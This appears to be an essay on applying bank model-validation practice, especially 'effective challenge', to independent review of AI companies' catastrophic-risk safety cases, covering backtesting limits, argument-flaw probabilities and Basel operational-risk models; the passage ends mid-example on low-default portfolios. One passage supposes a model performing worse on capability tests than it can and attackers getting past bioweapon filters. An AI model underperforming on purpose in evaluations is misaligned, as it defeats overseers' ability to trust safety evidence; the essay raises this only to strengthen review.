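# Effective challenge without outcome data: independent validation of AI against catastrophic risk

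## What banks mean by effective challenge

Effective challenge is a term from American bank supervision. It means critical review of a bank's mathematical models by people who did not build them, know enough to find the faults, and have enough standing to get the faults fixed. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made it the guiding principle of their 2011 joint guidance on models.

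Effective challenge is also useful outside banking, because companies that develop artificial intelligence now publish arguments that their systems will not cause a catastrophe, and somebody has to check those arguments. A bank can compare a model's forecasts with what later happened, but an AI company cannot do this for a catastrophe that its safety work is meant to prevent. It can still have its assumptions, evidence and reasoning reviewed as banks do, though people disagree about how useful that review is on its own.

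### Models, and why their builders should not be the only ones to check them

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), better known as SR 11-7, defines a model as any method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. For example, a bank's credit model for personal loans uses a formula fitted to past loans to estimate the probability that an applicant will default within, say, two years, based on the applicant's income, debts and repayment history. The loan officer sees this estimate before deciding whether to lend. A method with a quantitative output still counts as a model even if some of its inputs are expert judgment.

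Model risk is the harm that can follow when people act on model outputs that are wrong, or correct but misused. The credit model might contain an error in its data or mathematics. Or it might work well for the salaried employees whose loans the developers studied, but give misleading results when the sales department starts using it for the self-employed.

In 2017 a third agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the detailed guidance that went with the letter, with technical changes. The FDIC's version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, explains why a bank needs an independent check. Building a model takes much subjective judgment, so the developer is poorly placed to judge the result. The model's users are not much better placed, because they tend to complain about outputs that hurt them and keep quiet about outputs that help. A lending team with sales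 targets will contest a model that turns down too many applicants but accept one that approves too many, because the bank as a whole carries the loss. The FDIC text adds that validation matters particularly in good times, when estimates of risk drift toward optimism and recent data contain little sign of trouble.

SR 11-7 was guidance, not a regulation, so it uses the word "should". But it carried weight because the Federal Reserve addressed it to bank supervisors, for use when they assess how a bank manages its models.

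### The three elements of validation

Validation, in the 2011 guidance, has three core elements.

One is the evaluation of conceptual soundness. A validator, as banks call the reviewer, reads the documentation and asks whether the design, theory, data and assumptions suit the model's purpose. For the credit model, the validator also asks where the past loans came from. If the developers studied only customers whom the bank had approved, the data contain nothing about the people it turned away, and the model may misjudge anyone who resembles them. The validator also compares the design with alternatives, makes small changes to the inputs to see whether the output changes sharply (sensitivity analysis), and tries extreme values to find where the model fails. The validator can do all of this before any new loans go bad.

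Ongoing monitoring starts once the model is in use. The validator confirms that the data feeds are still accurate, that nobody has changed the code without approval, and that the bank is not using the model for customers or products it does not fit. Monitoring also covers overrides, the cases in which a loan officer ignores the model. If the officers keep doing better than the model, the model needs work. Monitoring also includes benchmarking, or comparing the model's outputs with those of another model. Two models can make the same mistake, and the agencies warned that a close match can give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

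Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. Its main form is backtesting, in which the bank checks predictions against results from a period that the developers did not use and that is long enough to cover the forecast period. Suppose the credit model gives each of 10,000 new borrowers a 2 percent chance of default within two years. The bank should then expect about 200 defaults. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so 190 or 215 defaults would be unremarkable, but 260 would be more than four standard deviations above the expected number, and the validator would look for a cause. In practice, defaults are not independent, because a recession hits many borrowers at once, so a real test would allow a wider range. Trading desks run a similar test with value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should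 exceed only rarely, say on one day in a hundred. The bank counts the days on which losses exceeded the estimate and checks whether those days cluster.

A good fit to the development data, or good performance on data that the developers had set aside, is part of building a model, and the FDIC text says that such results "are not substitutes for back-testing". It also describes outcomes analysis as a way for a bank to learn whether the expert judgment in a model was sound. This may be the hardest use of outcomes analysis to do without in AI, where so much of what anyone can say about catastrophe is expert judgment.

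### Incentives, competence and influence

The three elements describe what a validator does, while effective challenge sets conditions on who does it and what results. The Federal Reserve defined it in 2011 as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and "produce appropriate changes". Under this definition, even an excellent critique does not qualify if nobody acts on it.

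The agencies say that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Suppose the developers of the credit model used loans from years of low unemployment, so the model underestimates how many borrowers will default in a recession.

Incentives affect whether the validator raises this. If she works for the head of consumer lending and her bonus grows with the volume of loans, she has a reason to keep quiet. The agencies therefore wanted validators to be at a distance from developers and have no stake in the verdict, and they wanted pay and performance reviews to reward critical work. They did not treat a separate reporting line as proof of objectivity. Independence "is not an end in itself", according to the FDIC text, and supervisors should judge it by what validators do.

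She needs the competence to see the problem. That means knowing enough statistics to notice that the sample contains no recession, and enough about lending to understand why that matters for this product. The developer can explain the model to her but cannot be her only source. A bank may hire outside experts for the work, but someone inside the bank must still be able to understand and evaluate their findings.

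Influence determines what happens after the validator writes her report. She needs explicit authority to challenge the developers and escalate her findings, and the person she reports to needs enough rank to ensure that problems are fixed. Control staff should be able to restrict the model's use. As evidence of influence, the agencies sensibly named a pattern of actual cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of validation.

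The 2011 guidance also told internal audit to assess the validators' objectivity, competence and standing. Other signs of validation quality were the clarity of the documentation, the issues reviewers raised, and how management responded to them. None of these measures how many flaws the validators missed. A bank could tolerate that gap because backtesting would eventually expose some of the missed flaws, but the gap is much more serious without backtesting.

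### What a bank should do when the data are missing

The agencies foresaw in 2011 that banks would sometimes lack the data for validation, and they dealt with it in two places.

The first concerns a model the bank has not yet used. If there is too little data to validate it beforehand, the bank should document this, tell users and senior management, and offset the uncertainty with "other compensating controls". This applies especially to new models and to old models in new uses. The second concerns a bank that cannot run a key test, such as backtesting, because it lacks data or market prices. The bank should then pay even more attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether the use is appropriate, and senior managers should know those limitations when they rely on the model. The Federal Reserve letter lists steps they can take, including adjusting the model's output, restricting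 its use and relying on other models or approaches.

So a bank without outcome data should trust the model less and use it more narrowly. The agencies did not suggest that examining the assumptions more closely makes up for the missing test. They also did not think a bank could solve the problem by assuming the worst, because an extreme point on an estimated distribution may not be conservative if the distribution is wrong.

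They seem mostly to have been thinking of a temporary shortage of data. For models with long forecast horizons, the FDIC text recommends early-warning measures over shorter periods while the data for backtesting accumulate. But enough data never accumulated for some bank models, such as those for very rare losses, and these models are the closer precedent for AI.

### The April 2026 replacement

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's covering letter is SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC's bulletin is 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

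The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* retains the concept of effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate model risk and bring about appropriate changes, from development through to monitoring. These experts need the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get things changed. The material on competence and influence is almost unchanged, but there is less on incentives. The passages on pay and corporate culture are gone, and misaligned incentives appear only as an example of a conflict of interest. The agencies also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is consistent with the older remark that independence is a means to an end, but a bank could also quote it to justify saving money on a separate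 validation unit.

Outcomes analysis also remains, alongside conceptual soundness and ongoing monitoring. The Federal Reserve text still recommends it as a check on expert judgment, and backtesting is one of several forms it can take, depending partly on what data the bank has. The text no longer includes the warning that other tests are no substitute for backtesting, the call to review every model at least once a year, or the direct instruction about missing backtesting data. The closest equivalent to that instruction is advice for banks that must use a model before validation is complete, for instance because of "an urgent business need." It advises them to pay attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned, and consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

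The new guidance has less force behind it. The agencies state that non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism. The FDIC's notice, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), says that non-compliance "alone" will not. That word matters because a footnote to the guidance leaves room for action against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The law firm Davis Polk calls this footnote a backstop and reports that the 2011 guidance was widely seen as too prescriptive.

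Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Simpler kinds of AI remain in scope. In its bulletin, the OCC promised, "in the near future", a request for information (a formal call for public comment) on banks' use of AI. On June 12, CNA still described the request as something the agencies planned, in *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and it is unconfirmed whether they have issued it. FedScoop reported in *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* that the FDIC had published a request that mentions agentic AI, but that request concerns examinations of banks' information technology.

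On November 4, 2026, the OCC acted on its own and issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the federal government's new term for AI. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems. It creates no new expectations for banks, and its treatment of validation is permissive. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that uses with graver consequences "may warrant" more independent validation. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that the principles of model risk management may be instructive, but that a bank may adapt how often and how independently it validates. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reads the framework as also recognizing that validation at a single point in time may not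 suffice for systems whose behavior changes with each update or prompt.

### From credit models to safety cases

The OCC framework is about AI in everyday banking, such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. A reviewer concerned with catastrophic risk would examine different documents.

The main one is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company wants to release a model to the public and claims that the model will not give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company might argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, and cite tests in which it failed at the difficult laboratory steps. It might add that filters would block dangerous answers even if those tests had missed something, and report that hired attackers failed to get past the filters. A reviewer can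 doubt each part of this argument, since the model may have performed worse in the tests than it can, and the attackers may have given up sooner than a determined person would.

A risk report is an AI company's published assessment of the risk from its models. It may contain a safety case, or it may present evidence and a conclusion without fully stating the argument that connects them. In the second case, the reviewer also has to work out the argument.

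Most of this falls outside the 2011 definition of a model, because it need not produce a number. The Federal Reserve wrote in a footnote that banks' more qualitative approaches lay outside the guidance but still needed "a rigorous control process". The elements of validation apply to different degrees. The review of conceptual soundness applies almost fully, since a reviewer can examine the design, data and assumptions of a safety case much as a validator examines those of a credit model. Monitoring applies in part, because a company can watch for misuse and check whether its assumptions still hold after an update. Outcomes analysis can test some of the smaller claims, such as how often the filters stop the requests they should stop, but not the top-level claim that no catastrophe will follow.

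Without outcome data to show who was right, independent validation consists of adversarial review of assumptions, evidence and argument. Whether it is still valuable depends on whether the review finds flaws that would otherwise have been missed, and on whether anyone can distinguish a reviewer who finds them from one who simply approves the work.

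## Why reviewing an argument can inform when outcomes cannot

A bank that lacks the data to backtest a new credit model can usually wait until enough borrowers have repaid or defaulted. For an AI catastrophe, the only data a company hopes to collect is a run of years without one, which is weak evidence that the risk is low.

### What a clean record proves

If n independent trials each have the same probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, which is about 3/n because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains for self-driving cars, 95 percent confidence means only that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures over the distance driven would be at most 5 percent.

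To show that its system has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a company needs about 30,000 system-years without one. After ten years without a catastrophe from a single system, the upper bound on that chance is still 26 percent a year.

Engineers ran into this problem decades ago with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, testers would wait more than 1.1 million years for one unit to fail. With 10,000 units running side by side, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. Requirements of this order are reasonable for aircraft, because even a rate of one failure in a billion hours gives about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure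 in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an observer believes beforehand and updates it on the evidence. If an observer with no useful prior belief has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failure, her probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, she can therefore give the program only an even chance of getting through the next thousand. She could conclude from a thousand hours of testing that the program will probably last a million only if she more or less believed it before she started.

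Running 30,000 copies of a model for a year would give an AI company its 30,000 system-years only if the copies counted as independent trials, and they mostly don't. Copies of one model have the same faults, and a new way of tricking the model works on all of them. If the worry is that one determined attacker will find one weakness, a year of running every copy may be closer to one trial than to 30,000. Simulation also helps less than one might hope. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) acknowledged that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the results are then only as trustworthy as the test setup and whatever judges the outputs.

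AI systems also change before a long record could build up. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that each repair to a program may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. They saw no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time again. AI companies adjust or replace their models within months, and give them new tools and new users in between. Researchers on self-driving cars are trying to keep some of the old evidence usable after a change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for using safe driving before a change as evidence of safety after it, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. For an AI model with new abilities, that assumption is much of what the safety case has to establish.

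That leaves the prior belief, which people can sometimes justify by examining the design. Suppose engineers have studied a simple program closely enough to justify 90 percent confidence that it contains no faults. The worst case for the other 10 percent is a failure rate at which a faulty program would have had about a 49 percent chance of surviving the test. Even then, a clean test justifies 97 percent confidence in another clean period of the same length, compared with 50 percent for the observer without prior beliefs.

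This route is mostly unavailable for AI. Software that depends on machine learning to drive a car "cannot be expected to be fault-free", according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, regard AI as too opaque for the usual kind of assurance. The argument in an AI safety case may therefore well be wrong somewhere, and its reviewer needs a way to take that into account.

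### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that an expert who reports a probability of catastrophe is really reporting the probability given that the expert's own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

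Suppose a safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.000001 × 0.9, or 0.0000009, to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001. The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the analysis until the claimed risk was one in a billion would therefore hardly change the total, while cutting the chance of a flaw from 10 percent to 5 would nearly halve it.

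The least certain number in this calculation is the one in 1,000. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is if a safety case turns out to be wrong, and Ord and colleagues concede that this is the hardest term to estimate. But a reviewer can calculate how small it would have to be. With a 10 percent chance of a flaw, the second term stays below one in a million only if P(X | not A) is below one in 100,000, and a company that relies on its headline figure should give readers some reason to believe that. Littlewood and Strigini had suggested that engineers who want to be conservative should assume the system fails whenever an assumption behind the argument is false. A 10 percent chance of a flaw then means a risk of at least 10 percent. This seems too pessimistic for most AI safety cases, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

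The evidence that Ord and colleagues collected on whether 10 percent is a fair guess for the chance of a flaw comes from other fields. One statistical model of biomedical papers implied that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of them if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones get. This is a lower bound on the share of papers that are flawed, because a paper can be wrong without being bad enough to retract. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and transcription. Most of those errors would not invalidate a safety case, but AI safety cases are a new kind of document and rely heavily on judgment, so 10 percent does not look alarmist.

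The best example in their paper is the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One fear was that collisions could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. With even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimate.

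Physicists had reassured themselves partly with the point that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom examined this argument, without any accident to prompt them, and noticed that it proves less than it seems to. If such collisions did destroy planets, the only people left to consider the question would live on planets that had been lucky. The same problem affects a clean record for any disaster that would leave no observers. They corrected for the effect and estimated a risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original figure, though the correction itself depended on a complex model.

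Any argument may be flawed, so some doubt always remains, but a second, independent argument reduces it. Ord and colleagues praise a later analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider at CERN could produce a dangerous black hole for layering arguments in this way. It first argues that any such black hole would decay at once. In case that is wrong, it argues that a black hole that did not decay would probably also be unable to shed its electric charge, which it would have to do to be dangerous. In case that is wrong too, it shows that a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

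The decomposition matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Any realistic chance of error in the argument is far larger than that. If the claimed risk is 10 percent, a possible flaw changes little. The safety case a reviewer gets for releasing a particular model will normally conclude that the risk is very low, so the decomposition matters there. It matters less for general forecasts about AI because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, the probabilities of disaster people claim are very far from tiny.

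### Review as a detector

If most of the risk lies in undetected flaws, a review's value depends on how well it detects them. One can treat the review like a medical test. The numbers here are only an illustration.

Take 1,000 safety cases, of which 300 have a serious flaw. The reviewer has a detection rate of 60 percent (the share of flaws that she finds), so she catches 180 of the flawed cases and passes 120. Her false-alarm rate (the share of sound cases that she wrongly reports as flawed) is 20 percent, so she objects to 140 of the 700 sound cases and passes 560. In total she passes 680, and 120 of those are flawed. A clean review has lowered the chance of a serious flaw from 30 percent to about 18 percent. Writing π for the prior chance of a flaw, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

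P(flaw | clean review) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

When d and f are equal, they cancel and the answer is π, so the chance stays at 30 percent. This happens with a reviewer who passes everything (both rates are zero) and with one who tosses a coin (both are 50 percent). It also happens with a reviewer who finds 90 percent of flaws but objects to 90 percent of sound cases, so a high detection rate means little on its own.

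A clean review still leaves an 18 percent chance that the argument is flawed, which is not very reassuring. If a flawed argument means a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, as before, a clean review lowers the risk from about 3 in 10,000 to 1.8 in 10,000, still far above one in a million. Her review helps more when it finds flaws. If the companies repair all 180 without creating new ones, the share of the 1,000 safety cases that are flawed falls from 30 percent to 12 percent. But someone has to check all 320 of her objections, because only 180 are correct.

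If a second reviewer has the same two rates and makes mistakes independently of the first, two clean reviews bring the chance down to about 10 percent. But their mistakes probably won't be independent. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. Reliability improved much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for everybody. Similarly, a flaw that one competent reviewer has missed is more likely to be a difficult one, which a second reviewer is also more likely to miss. In the extreme case where the second reviewer always gives the same verdict as the first, the chance stays at 18 percent.

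### The premises of process assurance

Process assurance is confidence that comes from how people reached and challenged a safety conclusion, and not from observed outcomes. The case for it needs four premises:

1. Safety cases contain serious flaws that their authors have missed.
2. Outsiders can find a useful share of these flaws.
3. Someone can measure how good they are at it.
4. What they find changes decisions.

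If all four are true, review makes a company less likely to act on a flawed argument, and other people can estimate how much less likely. They can do this without waiting for a catastrophe, because flaws in arguments are common enough to be counted.

The first premise is the safest, given how often errors turn up in other technical work. RHIC supports the second, but the gap there lasted five years, and some errors last longer. Biologists put the number of human chromosomes at 48 for more than 30 years before correcting it to 46, and a bug in a standard Java search routine went unnoticed for nine years. A reviewer with a few weeks before a product launch should therefore expect to miss some errors.

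The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Without the two rates, nobody can use the formula, and a clean review could be anything from good evidence to no evidence at all. One way to estimate the rates is to give reviewers safety cases with deliberately planted errors.

The fourth premise is the "influence" part of effective challenge, and the physics examples are not encouraging. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction came long after RHIC had started, and it was reassuring, so it didn't show whether anyone would have switched the machine off. Ord and colleagues said that further analysis of the Large Hadron Collider was critical, but in the same passage they predicted that the project would probably go ahead without it.

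Littlewood and Strigini doubted claims based on process, for reasons that apply here. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an observer with no prior belief should put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 percent, far below what safety-critical systems need, and engineers rarely have good records of even that much success. They also complained that aviation authorities demanded a very low probability of failure and, since nobody could demonstrate it, settled for "some other, insufficient method of certification". In their 2011 retrospective, they also warned against schemes that reward compliance and give people little incentive to learn, which is close to the charge that validation is a ritual.

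This criticism succeeds against anyone who uses a good process to support a figure like one in a million. It has less force against the smaller claim that the four premises support, that a particular safety case is less likely to be seriously flawed after review than before, and that the size of the reduction depends on the reviewer's measured rates.

### Near misses as partial outcomes

Some people will say that the contrast between outcomes and arguments is overdrawn, because dangerous systems produce near misses. In a near miss, some of the steps toward an accident occur, but something stops it before it causes harm. Near misses are more common than accidents, and a company can learn from them without anyone dying. Similarly, Ord and colleagues recommend that when a risk estimate also predicts how often smaller disasters should happen, people check that prediction.

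This objection is partly right. Suppose a safety case for an AI model claims that its filters stop all but one in 10,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon. An audit of 100,000 attempts should find about 10 that got through. If it finds 50, the claim is wrong, and the company has learned this from ordinary outcome data. Any company that can collect such data should, and a reviewer should ask for it.

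But near misses cover only the early steps. To get from 50 breaches to a probability of catastrophe, the company still has to estimate how often the answers would be correct and how often the person would succeed in the laboratory, and then combine the estimates. Engineers calculate a machine's reliability from the reliability of its parts in much the same way, and Littlewood and Strigini note that this has worked well for mechanical and electronic systems. It works less well for design faults, because engineers often base their model of how the parts interact on the design itself, so a mistake in the design carries over into the model. The parts may also fail together. Someone skilled enough to get past the filters may be more likely than most to succeed in the laboratory, and multiplying the average rates would then understate the risk.

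An absence of near misses is even harder to interpret. It may mean that the system is safe, or that nobody was looking in the right place. People can also disagree about observed near misses. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, hot gas had damaged booster rocket seals on earlier shuttle flights, all of which returned safely. The engineer Roger Boisjoly took the damage as a warning. *Big Bang, Low Bar* calls NASA's response to him and his colleagues "disdainful". Both sides had much the same record but disagreed about what it implied for a launch in the cold. So near misses add to what a reviewer can check, but someone still has to review the argument that connects them to the catastrophe.

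### Hazards that nobody has listed

The other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a safety case lists five ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe and shows convincingly that each is very unlikely. Even if every step is correct, the model may still cause a catastrophe in a way the case does not list.

By Ord and colleagues' definition, such an argument is not sound. Soundness requires an adequate theory, an adequate model built from that theory, and correct calculations. A missing hazard is a failure of the model or the theory, so it belongs in the chance that the argument is flawed. Classifying it this way keeps the equation correct, but it doesn't help the reviewer find the missing hazard.

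Historical examples suggest that reviewers can find some errors and not others. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones, and a careful check of the calculations would have caught the mismatch. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which they knew was in the bomb. An outsider who asked about each ingredient might have found that omission. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. No reviewer of his day could have told him that radioactivity supplies additional heat, because nobody had discovered it yet.

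In the detector example, suppose that 100 of the 300 flawed safety cases omit a hazard that nobody yet knows about. Suppose also that the reviewer detects every flaw in the other 200, and that her false-alarm rate is still 20 percent. She passes 560 of the sound cases. She also passes 80 of the 100 with an unknown hazard, since she objects to the other 20 only by mistake. The chance of a serious flaw after a clean review is therefore 80 out of 640, or 12.5 percent, and further reviews of the same kind cannot lower it. Planted flaws do not reveal this remaining risk, because the people who plant them can use only hazards they have thought of.

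Engineers have dealt with this by limiting how much depends on the argument. Littlewood and Strigini report that under British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s, no one could assume a probability of failure on demand below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, however good the evidence for a particular program. A plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate mechanisms. An AI company could similarly limit how much confidence it places in any one safety case, and add safeguards that would still work if the case were wrong.

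## How banks validated models they could not backtest

Banks have already tried to validate models of events too rare to appear in their own records. From the mid-2000s, some large banks calculated how much capital they would need to survive the worst year in a thousand, using only a few years of their own loss data. Their validators had to judge these models mostly by how the modelers had built them.

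### The worst year in a thousand

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failures of people, processes and systems, or from outside events. Causes include rogue traders, forged checks, hackers, floods and errors in models. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where regulators from the main financial centers agree on common capital rules, added operational risk to those rules in the Basel II accord of 2004.

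Under the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, a bank could set its capital for operational risk with its own model if its supervisor approved. The model had to meet a standard comparable to a one-year holding period and a 99.9 percent confidence level, so losses should exceed the capital in only one year in a thousand. The Committee did not prescribe a modelling method or statistical distribution, but it required independent validation and at least five years of the bank's own loss data, or three when the bank first adopted the approach.

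Suppose a bank has used such a model for ten years, and its losses have never exceeded the estimate. If the model is right, losses exceed the estimate in one year out of a thousand, and the chance of such a record is 0.999¹⁰, or 99 percent. If the true rate is ten times higher, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or 90 percent. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance that the model is right at 52 percent. Ruling out the higher rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 years without a loss above the estimate, by the 3/n rule.

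A supervisor could do better by pooling data from many banks. Over ten years, a hundred banks give 1,000 bank-years, in which the supervisor should expect one breach if the models are right and ten if the true rate is ten times higher. But this would test the models only on average, and banks often suffer large losses together, as when many paid settlements over mortgages after the 2008 crisis.

The bank can't reliably estimate its rare, huge losses from its smaller ones either. Suppose it records 100 losses a year above €10,000, which the Committee gave as an example of a reporting threshold, and that the chance of a loss exceeding x euros is (10,000/x)^α, a common assumption where a few huge events dominate. After five years the bank has 500 losses, enough to estimate α to within about 0.1. If its estimate is 1.1, the true value could plausibly be 1.0 or 1.2. The size of single loss that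 the bank should expect to exceed once in a thousand years is €1 billion if α is 1.0, and about €150 million if α is 1.2. Both figures are right only if the formula still holds for losses far larger than any the bank has seen.

People in the field knew this early on. Roger Cole, a Federal Reserve official closely involved in drafting Basel II, said in *Key compromises made on op risk* that 99.9 percent "has to be regarded as a soft standard". Mignola went further in *Uphill struggle*, arguing that banks could not measure risk at that level.

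### What the validators checked instead

The Basel Committee required every model to use the bank's own losses, losses at other banks, scenarios from experts, and factors describing the bank's business and internal controls. Where a business had few recorded losses but could suffer very large ones, the Committee accepted that scenarios and control factors might count for more than the loss data. The models therefore relied most on judgment in businesses that had little loss data to check it against.

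Banks usually collected the scenarios in workshops, where experienced managers and risk specialists estimated how large a severe but plausible loss might be. Suppose a workshop on rogue trading concludes that the bank should expect a loss above €50 million once in ten years and one above €200 million once in 50 years. A modeler can fit the same kind of curve through these two points and extend it, which puts the once-in-a-thousand-years loss at about €2.6 billion. A validator might then test the model's sensitivity by changing the second answer from €200 million to €150 million, which lowers the estimate to about €1.2 billion. Few managers could say with confidence which of the two answers was better, so the validator has learned, without waiting for an actual loss, that the model's output depends on a distinction the experts cannot make.

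The Committee wanted banks to compare these expert assessments with actual losses over time. Banks can do this at least roughly for the once-in-ten-years figure, but they can hardly do it for the extrapolation.

Validators could compare a bank's scenarios with losses at other banks. The Committee asked for the size of each loss, the scale of the business where it happened, and its causes, so that a bank could judge whether the same thing might happen to it. A bank could judge this too optimistically, excluding a competitor's loss on the grounds that its own controls were better, or scaling the loss down because its trading desk was smaller. A validator could ask for the reason behind each exclusion and check whether the bank had applied the same rule to small losses as to large ones.

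Validators could find other errors by examining the model's structure. The Committee warned against double counting, which could happen if managers in a workshop lowered their estimate of fraud losses because of a new control and the modeler then lowered it again through the control factor. It also required banks to add up the capital for different kinds of operational loss unless they could justify assuming that the losses would not all happen together. A validator could ask for that justification and check whether it would hold in a crisis. She could also build a simpler benchmark model, or fit a different curve to the same data, and see how much the results differed.

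A careful validator could catch serious mistakes with these checks. But two validators could carry them out competently and still approve models whose results differed by a factor of five, because both models rested on defensible assumptions.

### Why the Basel Committee gave up on the models

The Basel Committee reported in 2006 that the range of banks' practice on any given issue tended to be "quite broad". A later report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, explained that supervisors had at first allowed flexibility to help a young discipline grow, though they were not prepared to accept whatever a bank chose to do.

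About a decade after the approach began, the Committee's secretary general, Bill Coen, said in *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling* that views on it "largely converge". According to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, the Committee proposed in March 2016 to replace it and the simpler methods with a single standardized formula, and published the final version in December 2017. The Committee said it was making the change because the models were complex and the wide range of modeling practices made banks' capital figures hard to compare. The new formula depends on a bank's size, measured mainly from its income, and on its past losses, although national regulators may leave the losses out.

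Practitioners quoted in *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk* called the withdrawal of the AMA a "tantrum-like reaction" without evidence behind it. In *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) argued that the new formula was unstable and insensitive to risk, and that regulators should standardize the internal models instead of abolishing them. They have a point about sensitivity, since two banks with the same income and past losses get the same capital requirement even if one has just halved its fraud controls.

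The withdrawal gives reason to doubt that review can certify a very small probability. Validators could reject an indefensible assumption, but without outcome data they could not show that €300 million was closer to the truth than €900 million. Even good review therefore left a wide range of acceptable estimates, and banks had a financial reason to argue for the low end, because a lower estimate meant they needed less capital.

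It is weaker evidence about whether the validators found errors. The Committee complained that the results were not comparable, which could be true even if every validator did excellent work. Banks still saw some value in the models. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* describes their plans to use them under Pillar 2 of the Basel rules, where supervisors discuss with each bank whether its particular risks call for more capital than the minimum. A model with a debatable output can still be useful in that discussion, because using it requires the bank to list what could go wrong and defend its assumptions.

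### Loans on which nobody has defaulted

Some loan portfolios have a milder version of this problem. A bank that lends to governments, other banks or a handful of large projects may go years without a default. Its observed default rate is then zero, though nobody believes the true probability of default is that low.

*Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) proposed using the highest probability of default that is still compatible with the record. Its example is a bank with 800 borrowers in three grades, with 100 in A, the safest, 400 in B and 300 in C. None of them defaulted in the past year. The bank assumes only that its ranking is correct, meaning that A is no riskier than B and B is no riskier than C.

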